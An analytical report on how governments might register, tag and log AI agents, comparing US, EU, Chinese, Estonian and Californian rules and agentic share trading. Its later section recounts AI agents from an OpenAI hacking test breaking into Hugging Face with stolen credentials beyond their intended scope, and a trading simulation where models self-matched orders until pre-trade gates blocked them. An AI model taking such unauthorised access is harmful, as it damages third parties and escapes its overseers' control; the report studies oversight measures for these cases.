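The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, declaring for themselves that they met the terms. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Since the draft requires only registration before access, an agent could apparently operate for months before anyone checked the provider's claims. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used to collect Facebook users' data. Self-attestation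 might not have stopped an app like that, because its makers could have declared it harmless.

Certification might catch more. Certifiers would publish their standards and periodically assess agents against them, and the FTC would presume that a certified provider was complying unless someone showed otherwise. The draft excludes any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But a certifier that earned all its revenue from ten providers could satisfy this rule, and it might still hesitate to fail one of them. TRUSTe had many customers, yet it certified websites' privacy policies without much checking.

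Under Warner's draft, people who run an agent only for themselves count as providers, so a programmer who wrote a script to manage her own social media account would have to register with the FTC before using the platform's agent interface. India and China both set activity thresholds for traders' programs, but Warner's draft sets a size threshold only for platforms.

### Action records, sub-agents and penalties in the draft

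Registered agents would owe their users duties similar to those of a lawyer or a trustee. They could not benefit themselves at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

An agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. The FTC would not automatically receive a copy, so the draft would create nothing like the Consolidated Audit Trail. The records would help a customer find out why her agent had bought the wrong ticket. They would be less useful against a customer who had used an agent to defraud somebody, because users can tell the agent to delete its records, although the platform would still have its own.

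The FTC could use its existing powers to investigate a provider, but it would first need a reason to suspect that provider. Providers would have no duty to look for patterns involving other companies' agents. However, the draft instructs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for auditable records, revocable permissions and checks on an agent's registration. A common record format would spare later investigators some of the work that SEC staff faced in 2010.

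An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, which the user could later withdraw. The second agent would have the same duties as the first. This is stricter than current technical standards, which often cannot show whether a sub-agent's permission came from the user. However, the clause seems to cover only agents that somebody else operates, so a provider that split a task among twenty of its own agents would probably not need the user's permission.

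Platforms would have limited power to control agents' access. They could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or whose user had withdrawn consent. They could also charge for heavy use, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, which would publish them. The provider would then have 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC.

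If a provider broke its duties, the FTC could remove it from the register and seek fines. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a fault that harmed 10,000 customers would be 10,000 violations. Deregistration might worry a large company more than fines, because the company would lose its right of access to the biggest platforms.

The draft does not directly forbid an unregistered agent from using the ordinary website. The platform could block the agent, but would have to detect it first. The duties also apply only to the largest platforms, so a small airline would gain neither an interface for agents nor a reliable way to recognise them.

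### China's standard for connecting agents

On June 26, 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation published the country's first national standard for connecting AI agents. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that it has seven parts, including ones on the overall architecture, identity codes and the tools agents use. State television described the aim as a single system for managing the identities of all AI agents, so that agents from different organisations could work together securely.

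The standard is probably not binding. Chinese law divides national standards into mandatory ones, which mostly concern health and safety, and recommended ones, which usually include technical standards for connecting products. Cao also calls this one a guideline. State television advertised its commercial benefits, saying companies could plug in standard components and bring products to market faster.

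A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid if regulators refer to it or state-owned companies require suppliers to follow it. That could happen faster in China than in the United States. For now, a Chinese company that ignores the identity codes probably risks little more than being unable to connect to other companies' agents. China's reporting rules for program trading are much stricter.

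It is also unclear how much an investigator could learn from an identity code. A code would be valuable if it led to a verified company. If it led only to a description the company wrote itself, it would be closer to the agent cards that engineers from Cloudflare and Amazon have proposed.

### Registration and logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. It sorts AI systems largely by their intended use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits will generally be "high-risk", because the Act lists both uses, while one that books flights is not, however many people use it.

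Before selling most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in the EU AI Act, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities that use such a system must register too. Anyone can search most of the database, but only certain authorities can see the entries on policing, migration and border control.

An entry in the database describes a product, its purpose and its provider. It does not list the copies in use or what they have done, so one entry could cover a hundred employers' hiring agents. A rejected applicant who knew which product the employer had used could look up its provider, but she could not learn from the database that an agent had rejected her.

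High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically while they run. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. Regulators can request the logs. Six months is short for detecting bias in hiring, which may become visible only after several rounds of recruitment.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

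### The European duty to disclose

The AI Act's disclosure duty has applied since August 2, 2026, its original start date. It covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers should therefore learn that the caller is a machine. But if the same agent books through the restaurant's website, the duty does not seem to apply, because the agent is interacting with another computer. An email that a clerk reads the next morning is harder to classify. The flight purchase in the earlier example would probably require no disclosure, since the airline's software sold the ticket.

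The required disclosure is also limited. The machine must tell the restaurant that it is a machine, but it does not have to name its user or operator. If it books forty tables and nobody comes, the restaurant's owner may have only a phone number to trace.

Companies that break the disclosure duty or the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those fines are large enough to influence a company that sells agents to millions of people, but they would do little about an agent that someone builds at home and uses privately.

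### California's bot law and the evidence on compliance

California has had a narrower disclosure law since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure is enough to avoid liability.

The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or almost all, automated, so an account that a customer shares with an agent may not count. The intent requirement is another obstacle to applying the law to agents. An agent that buys a ticket is not trying to persuade the airline to buy anything, and its user may never have considered whether the airline would mistake it for a person.

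The law sets no penalty of its own, so state lawyers have to rely on California's general unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. There is little public evidence about how many bots comply, partly because a researcher would first have to find the ones that pass for people.

Companies have a commercial reason not to comply with disclosure rules. Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold about as well as the company's skilled staff. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers are more used to AI now, so the effect may have shrunk.

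The closest measurement of compliance comes from a different disclosure law, New York City's requirement that employers using certain automated hiring tools publish a bias audit and notify applicants. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the rule applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers make that judgment themselves. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the rule or isn't covered by it.

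Disclosure rules for agents have the same weakness, because an account that discloses nothing may belong to a person, an exempt agent or an agent that is breaking the law. An exchange, by contrast, can reject an order with a blank field.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What is registered, and by whom | Who can see it | What is logged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's bill (approved by cabinet) | A code for a person's agents, by that person | Authorities checking whom an agent acts for | No central log of actions announced | None announced |
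| AI AGENT Act (discussion draft) | Provider, with the FTC | FTC; platforms could check registration status | Agent's actions, available to the user | Fines and deregistration |
| China's standard (probably voluntary) | Identity codes for agents; registration procedure unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably none of its own |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for listed uses) | System and provider, by the provider; use by public authorities | Mostly public | Events while the system runs, for at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
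| EU AI Act, disclosure (in force) | Nothing | The person dealing with the AI | Nothing | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's bot law (in force) | Nothing | The person dealing with the bot | Nothing | Up to $2,500 per violation under a general law |

No government has announced automatic reporting for AI agents equivalent to Europe's transaction reports. The FTC and European regulators could obtain logs, but they would have to know whom to ask, and ask before the logs were deleted.

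Estonia may come closest to a broad view of what agents do, because many of its agents' actions would reach the state's own computers. If public services recorded the agent code with each form, officials could count how many tax returns or permit applications came from agents and notice a surge. They could also refuse forms from agents without a code. But Mari could give a program her own login, and the tax office would then count its work as hers. The state's records would also miss her agent's purchases from foreign airlines.

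## AI agents that place trades under existing rules

AI agents have also begun to trade shares, in a market that already has registers, order records and gatekeepers. In 2026 several brokers let customers connect an agent to their accounts, so the existing rules now have to cover orders that a language model chose.

### How brokers let agents in

The online broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' agents on May 27. A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. She opens a separate account for the agent and deposits money. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account but can read the positions, balances and order history of all her accounts.

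The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool for simulating an order and getting warnings before sending it. It also cautions that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

At first, agents could trade only shares. The comparison site Finder reports that they can now also trade options and crypto, and that Robinhood has added agents to its own app that ask for approval by default. About 200,000 customers have opened agent accounts and generated more than $1.6 billion of trading, or roughly $8,000 per account. The total is tiny for the US market. According to The Information, some customers seem to use their agents mainly for research, or run several in competition to compare results.

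ThinkMarkets, IG and eToro offer similar connections. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) counts ten major brokers and platforms that offer them, nine of which allow Claude.

Robinhood's separate account works rather like a tag, because it lets the broker tell which orders came from an agent. Customers have little reason to hide their agents, since the official connection is easier than a workaround. Robinhood makes most of its money from customers' trading, so it wants the business, whereas Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out.

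But this information stays with the broker. The Consolidated Audit Trail has no field for algorithm codes, so a US regulator would see only a customer's order. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked the agent to do and what it did. It is less clear how that works with an outside agent, because the customer talks to it in another company's app. Robinhood also says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these agents, and that the customer bears all the risk of their orders.

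### A customer who asks an agent to reduce her risk

Suppose a customer of a Dutch broker owns €20,000 worth of shares, including €14,000 in one chipmaker. She tells her AI agent "reduce my risk" and leaves for work. The agent decides to sell €8,000 of the chipmaker's shares and buy a bond fund. It picks a price for each order and sends both orders to the broker at 10:05.

Under the interpretation in ESMA's February briefing, this is algorithmic trading, because a program chose what to trade, when, at what price and in what quantity. ESMA even lists automatic portfolio rebalancing and risk adjustments among its examples. The answer depends on what the customer leaves to the agent:

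| What the customer does | Algorithmic trading? | Where the agent appears in the exchange's record |
|---|---|---|
| Tells it to sell 40 shares now at €150 | Probably not, because the agent decides nothing | Nowhere |
| Asks it which shares are risky, then places an order herself | No, unless another program executes the order | Nowhere |
| Says "reduce my risk" and approves each order | Yes | Probably nowhere |
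| Says "reduce my risk" and lets it trade alone | Yes | Probably nowhere |
| Lets the broker manage her money with the broker's own agent | Yes | In the investment-decision field, under the broker's code |

It is hard to tell whose algorithm an AI trading agent is, because the developer trained the model, the customer wrote the instruction and the broker provided the connection. EU duties to test and control algorithms fall mainly on investment firms. The customer is not one, and the developer probably isn't either.

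The rules may still cover the broker, because ESMA considers a firm that executes orders from another market participant's algorithm to be engaged in algorithmic trading itself. If only one of the parties is an investment firm, that firm must comply with the rules. However, ESMA's example involves two firms, and ESMA may not have had a customer with a chatbot in mind. The broker's responsibility is clearer when it offers the agent in its own app, since a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance.

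A disclaimer like Robinhood's would not free a European broker in either position from these duties, because ESMA does not accept that a contract can transfer them. The disclaimer might still determine who bears the customer's losses. ESMA's briefing is not binding, and a court could read the law differently.

A supervisor would find the customer's identifier on the order but no code for the agent, even though the agent's choices made the order algorithmic. European firms fill in the investment-decision field only for decisions they make themselves, and this decision came from outside the broker. The execution field would probably identify the broker's routing program. Under India's retail rules, the order would at least be marked as automated.

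### When the prompt or the model changes

The next morning the customer adds "but keep the chipmaker" to her instructions. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Taken literally, that definition covers her addition, and the broker would have to record, approve and test the change.

Switching from Claude to ChatGPT would also count as a material change, since ESMA lists replacing an outside provider as an example. Retraining the model would count too, and it could change thousands of customers' agents overnight without any action by the customers or their brokers. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

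Brokers cannot test every instruction their customers type, and testing even one would prove little, because the same instruction can produce different orders. Adoni reports that leading models trading real money in public contests made wildly different decisions when given identical instructions, and that most lost money.

EU rules largely let the firm decide whether a material change makes a new algorithm that needs a new code. A new code for every prompt would be useless, since a supervisor would face millions of codes that each appeared on a few orders. It would be better to give each customer's agent one lasting code and store the model's version and the customer's instruction with every order. If many accounts sold the same share one morning, a supervisor could then check whether their agents used the same version. At present the broker may have neither the version nor the instruction,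 because the developer controls the version and the instruction is in the developer's app.

### What regulators said in 2026

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to a central bankers' conference in Portugal on June 30, that financial rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She added that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to review everything an agent does. According to Adoni, she made the same point about the speed of agentic trading when answering questions afterwards. A news report on the website of the exchange company Euronext described the speech as a departure from years of official insistence that existing frameworks were enough.

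Breeden worried that many trading agents might react to the same event in the same way and deepen a market fall. She did not think this was happening yet, since trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a crash.

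An exchange can use a circuit breaker to stop all trading without any identifiers. To stop only the faulty agents, it would have to know which orders came from them, and the European order record would not identify them.

The FCA has put more emphasis on human oversight. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wants the right level of oversight, along with clear accountability, to support consumers' confidence, according to an article co-written by the lawyer Damian Carolan. Rathi and Breeden do not necessarily disagree, because a person can oversee an agent by setting its limits and checking the results without approving each order. Carolan also describes a paper on payments made by AI agents, in which the FCA's head of innovation and others suggest that firms ask whom an agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer documented that permission, what records exist and who is liable. The FCA's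 Mills Review of AI in finance, published in July, discussed agents but did not directly address agentic trading.

American regulators have said less. FINRA's 2026 oversight report listed agents that act without human validation as a risk for brokers to manage, according to Finder. In a June 23 letter led by Foster and Sherman (2026), Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. They asked whether the SEC required order limits or transaction logs, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduced the broker's duties. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, found no public reply by August 13.

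### Whether existing duties are enough

Bonabi (2026), in *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, argues that AI agents change little, because investors have connected programs to their brokers for decades. Investors now write their instructions in English instead of code, but they still choose the strategy and the broker still provides access to the market. Bonabi, a regulatory lawyer who founded a compliance software company, would govern the agents through firms' existing duties to supervise new products and keep records. Six months after a trade, a firm should be able to use those records to reconstruct the customer's instruction, the AI's interpretation of it and the resulting order.

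This works well for "sell 40 shares at €150" but less well for "reduce my risk", because there the customer sets a goal and leaves the strategy to the agent. Bonabi accepts that the legal analysis becomes more complex as a product moves from carrying out instructions to making discretionary decisions. A customer can cause that shift by changing one sentence of a request, even if the broker doesn't change the product.

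Foster and Sherman doubt that existing duties cover everyone they should. AI developers have so far worked largely outside securities regulation, although their models make or enable investment decisions for the public. In their letter, Foster and Sherman ask when a developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether Congress needs to pass new laws.

Bonabi has the better case on responsibility for a single trade. The customer authorised the agent, the broker accepted the order, and a court can divide the loss between them as it would in other disputes. But even perfect records at every broker would not show a regulator that customers of nine brokers were all selling because of the same model update. Somebody would have to combine the records, which would need a common field identifying the model, and no existing duty requires that field.

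### The TradeGauntlet experiments

Some of the disagreement is about how agents behave when they trade, which researchers can test. In *TradeGauntlet*, published in November 2026, Nandi, Bose and colleagues built a simulated market to compare controls on trading agents.

They tested two kinds of gate that check orders before they reach the market. The per-order gate rejected any order for more than twice the quantity usually available at the best price. It also rejected orders that would occupy a third price level on one side of the market or trade with the account's own waiting orders. The aggregate gate added a cap on the total of the account's waiting orders on each side. If both limits were 20 lots, six orders of 10 lots would each pass the size check, but the cap would stop the third. ESMA similarly expects firms to check the total of an algorithm's small orders as well as each one.

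The traders were two AI models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute during a 12-minute session, the model received the current orders in the market, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, then replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, and half the sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku ran 1,440 sessions and Sonnet ran 240, which cost $18.60 in total.

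In the buying task, neither model triggered an alert. Sonnet bought nearly all 40 lots and Haiku about 60% of them. In the market-making task, every alert was for a self-match, in which a model's new order traded with one of its existing orders. Such trades can give a false impression of activity even if nobody intended it.

| Model | Reminder | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
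|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | No | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | No | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | Yes | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | Yes | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet | No | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | No | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | Yes | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | Yes | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gate made self-matches impossible, so the zeros are not evidence that the models behaved better. The gate also reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels and 9 exceeded the aggregate cap, so a broker might recover much of the lost trading by relaxing the price-level limit. The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable drawback. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and with it Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots for no detectable benefit.

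Nandi and colleagues also ran simple programs with legitimate tasks through the gates. The cap at twice the usual quantity hardly affected programs carrying out an order, but one patient market maker lost 31% of its volume, with no detectable change in profit. A cap half that size shut out the larger market makers almost entirely. In other tests, strategies designed to avoid the fixed alert rules succeeded. A detector trained on examples caught them, but it also flagged 15% of a large legitimate market maker's sessions.

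A simulation can run two controls on the same sequence of prices, which is impossible in a live market, but it cannot show how often customers' agents break the rules. Both models came from Anthropic, 7% to 8% of the sessions were incomplete because of unreadable replies, and the researchers wrote the alert rules. Few customers will ask an agent to be a market maker. The buying task is closer to what they want, and it produced no alerts, which is mildly reassuring. The experiment could not test for herding because only one agent was in the market at a time.

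The results also show why exchange records alone would be misleading. Sonnet's gates rejected 16 orders that would have traded against Sonnet's own orders. A real broker's gate would stop such orders before they reached the exchange, so only the broker would know that the agent had tried to place them.

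## Whether the trading model can extend to the whole economy

Regulators could mark AI agents' share orders by adding one field, because brokers and exchanges already check and record every order. Outside trading, they would have to build most of that system first. Tagging works on exchanges because six conditions more or less hold:

- licensed gatekeepers can refuse an untagged order;
- orders have a standard format;
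- everyone agrees on what counts as an order;
- firms' clocks roughly match;
- one regulator has authority over the market;
- penalties reach the firm responsible.

### Gatekeepers, formats and countable events

The first three conditions depend on where the agent acts.

| Where the agent acts | Who could refuse it | Shared format | What an authority could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Card network or bank | Yes | Payments |
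| Government portals | The agency | Usually one for each service | Forms |
| Models hosted by a company | The host | Differs between hosts | Requests to the model |
| Websites, through an ordinary browser | The site, if it detects the agent | No | Clicks or pages |
| Email | The mail provider | For the message, not its purpose | Messages |
| Models on the user's own computer | Nobody | No | Nothing visible from outside |

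Card payments most resemble share orders, because banks are licensed and could refuse an agent's payment that lacks the card networks' flag. Public offices could likewise refuse forms that agents submit without a similar flag.

Companies that host AI models need no licence, but they can cut off customers, and some already try to separate agents from other uses. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, sorts its customers' access keys by type of use. Keys labelled "agentic" accounted for 76% of its traffic in October, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The label suggests that a customer runs agents but does not show what the agents did.

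An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no such host. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's platform had only about 271,000 daily users at the end of September. Both figures cover only people who connect to DeepSeek's own servers, so they exclude anyone running a DeepSeek model elsewhere.

A gatekeeper also needs a reason to check agents' credentials. *How to Count AIs* argues that many businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, because checks cost money and drive away customers, and it is hard to blame a business for something it never asked about. The article therefore proposes a legal duty to check, possibly with joint liability for businesses that don't.

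The lack of a common format is a problem even where the law requires records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify what the log of an agent's session should contain. Some payment protocols already produce receipts, but Mao and colleagues found these insufficient for financial rules, which can require a firm to know who ultimately owns the money and how much risk has built up over many payments.

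Deciding what to count is also hard. One flight booking might involve a single payment, thirty web pages and two hundred clicks. Counting agents is no easier. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, a user taps "Yes" to improve a slow internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' models. That could count as one agent, eighteen, or more. An authority would do better to count effects on other people, such as payments, official forms and new accounts, because those stay the same no matter how many copies do the work.

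### Clocks, regulators and penalties

Synchronised clocks are probably the easiest condition to meet and the least important. Even if two computers disagree by a second, their records can usually show whether a customer gave permission before her agent paid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder problem, which is that existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction, while an investigator may have to combine logs from several agents and organisations to find out who authorised an action. A case number shared across those logs would help more than better clocks. If an agent runs on a home computer, the owner can change the clock, so the time recorded by the business that received the request is more trustworthy.

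Even American trading has no single regulator, since the SEC oversees shares and the CFTC oversees futures. Outside trading, one agent's tasks in a single morning could involve three otherwise unrelated authorities.

Each government office can set rules for its own portal, but Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). *How to Count AIs* suggests that countries recognise each other's registrations, as they do for companies. It predicts that if a few large countries went first, others would have strong reasons to follow.

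Penalties work in trading because a firm can lose its licence and has a clear duty to report. The firm cannot easily pass that duty to another company. FINRA recommends that brokers check their CAT reports against their own records even when another company submits the reports. Banks and large agent operators could face similar duties. A fine is a weaker threat to someone who runs an agent at home, or to a foreign operator that can close one website and open another.

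It is also unclear which firm would be responsible. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examined the rules in five jurisdictions and found no established liability framework for autonomous agents in any of them. The AI Act, for example, sorts systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds the permission its user gave it.

### How much data agents would produce

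Nobody has measured how many actions the world's agents take. The market researcher IDC forecast in *Agent Adoption* (December 2025) that there will be more than 1 billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, and that they will take over 217 billion actions a day. Those figures imply about 25 million agents in 2025 and about 217 actions per agent per day in 2029. At a constant growth rate, there would be about 63 million agents in 2026.

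TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives a separate count of 4.95 million agents for China in 2026.

The table assumes 217 actions per agent per day in every year. It compares the result with the average of 611 billion records that the CAT received per trading day in 2024, a figure calculated from the SEC's annual total.

| Case | Agents | Records per action | Records per day | Share of the CAT's volume |
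|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 | 4.95 million | 1 | 1.1 billion | 0.2% |
| World, 2026 | 63 million | 1 | 14 billion | 2% |
| World, 2029 | 1 billion | 1 | 217 billion | 36% |
| World, 2029, with fuller records | 1 billion | 10 | 2.2 trillion | 355% |

To match the CAT in 2026, each of the 63 million agents would have to take almost 10,000 actions a day.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. IDC's forecast focuses on business software and predates Muse and Dots, so it may leave out many personal agents. The number of users on DeepSeek's agent platform grew nearly sixfold in less than six weeks, and no annual growth rate would have captured that. The CAT's planners also underestimated its volume by roughly a factor of ten.

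Even so, the cost of a central database would be manageable. At the CAT's rate of about $1.60 per million records, the 2029 volume would cost about $130 million a year with one record per action and $1.3 billion with ten. Agents' records would be longer than those of share orders, and businesses would also have to pay for their own reporting systems.

Storing everything agents read and write would also be feasible. OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, in October. If a token averages four bytes, the share from agents would fill about 2.4 million gigabytes, which a large technology company could easily store. The greater obstacle is that much of this text would be private.

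The variety of agents' actions is the harder problem. The CAT holds many records, but nearly all describe a few kinds of event, such as placing, changing or cancelling an order. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks publicly released tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. The number of these tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in about a year, and their uses can be as different as opening a calendar and moving cryptocurrency. Nobody could design a separate type of record for each tool, but a general record that an agent had used some tool at 10:05 would be of little use to an investigator.

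AISI's work also shows that an official body can learn something about agents without a registry. By counting tools and downloads, it can see which tools developers are building and how fast those tools spread, but not who uses them or for what.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using monitoring software that sorts security alerts with AI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company attributed the attack to autonomous agents but said it did not know which model they used or who ran them. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and had used its own AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days.

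The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities. Its later technical report dates the compromise to July 11–13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected behaviour in one of the company's tests, but they did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.

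They made the connection on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI computer during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after the first disclosure.

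A registry of agents would probably have made little difference. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a registry of commercial products would have left it out. Even with a complete registry, Hugging Face would have needed an identifier to look up. An emergency contact list for AI developers might have been more useful, since Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI computer in its records. It is unclear when its staff found the name or whether they recognised it.

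Tags would not have helped much either. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet, so it had little reason to tag their visits to other companies' sites, and the agents used other people's credentials. An unverified tag can also mislead. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on July 30 Hugging Face had to correct its account of outside involvement because an unknown third party had labelled a service with the name of another project, CyberGym.

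Shared logs would have been the most useful, because the two companies made the connection by comparing credentials. If Hugging Face had sent the affected credentials to the main AI developers on July 16, OpenAI could have searched its records and might have found the match up to four days earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face was over by July 16, but OpenAI's agents were still getting into parts of OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

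To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to act on earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to a similar test but decided they did not need to stop it. They knew which agents were responsible, much as the exchange knew whom to ask about Sarao's trades.

Outsiders had to wait for the companies to publish what they knew. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI had promised to publish its findings without saying when. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses the company of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Such a case can last for years, so a duty to preserve logs might help the court more than any identifier would.

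### Criminals, privacy, cost and blame

Criminals will not register their agents truthfully. Gatekeepers could turn away agents without identifiers, but a criminal could take over an honest person's account instead, and any identifier would then lead to the victim. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a year of data from the security company Human Security, which covers only the company's own platform. Attempts by bots to take over accounts fell by more than 30%, but among those that remained, attacks after login rose fourfold.

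*How to Count AIs* adds two cases in which checks by the other party fail. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and the buyer and seller of illegal goods may both want secrecy.

Identification is more useful for faults and accidents involving people who have nothing to hide, and these matter a great deal. The sale that SEC and CFTC staff blamed for setting off the Flash Crash was legal, and the fund behind it had no reason to hide it. If honest people's agents carry identifiers, investigators also have fewer unidentified agents to examine.

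The privacy objection is stronger, and opponents of the CAT already raise it. *The SEC’s CAT has hidden in alleys long enough* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, calls the CAT a "massive, invasive database of Americans' personal information". The SEC had by then let the exchanges remove names, but a database of agents' actions could reveal far more than one of share orders. Flanagan gives examples of people using agents to look for affordable housing, work out whether they can afford to retire, or navigate websites because of a disability. In the last case, even a tag showing that someone uses an agent could be sensitive.

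*How to Count AIs* answers with the example of a credit card. The shop checks that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal order requires it to release them. The customer's agent would need a different code for each business, so that businesses could not combine their records on the customer. The company that issued the codes could link them for an investigator with a court order, but the ability to link them would make it an attractive target for thieves.

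Small operators would find identification expensive because much of the cost is fixed. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, so they could not easily tell from the key which agent had acted. Many companies would have to reorganise their accounts before they could tag their agents. A bank can assign staff to do that and check the reports daily, but a travel agency with three employees cannot. Payment companies and model hosts could do most of the work for small customers, which would be cheaper but give those large companies still more data and power.

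Identifiers could also shift blame to users. If a faulty update makes an agent ignore its customer's €200 limit, and the code on the purchase identifies only the customer, the company that caused the fault may escape attention. Courts do not have to accept this. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, an American court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

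A more complete record protects users best. If it includes the operator, the model's version and what the customer authorized the agent to do, the customer can use it to show that she never allowed a purchase. A code that identifies only the user, like the one Estonia plans, would not be enough to show this.

### Four designs

Regulators could adapt the trading model in at least four ways, each with a precedent in finance.

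| Design | Precedent | What an authority would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | CAT | Actions across all reporting businesses | Privacy, and the lack of a common format |
| Local logs, produced on request | Blue sheets | Detailed records of agents it asks about | It must know whom to ask, and in time |
| Tags at gatekeepers | Algorithm codes on European orders | Payments or forms that pass through them | Misses everything else |
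| Registration above a threshold | Large trader rule | Who runs the largest numbers of agents | Misses small operators and individual actions |

In the earlier example, forty thousand agents from one operator all reserve and release airline seats on the same evening. An authority with a central database could find this pattern if airlines had to report reservations. But the authority would also hold records of millions of ordinary trips, and it would have to persuade airlines around the world to report in the same format. The CAT took twelve years to complete, even though it covered a single industry that already had a common reporting format.

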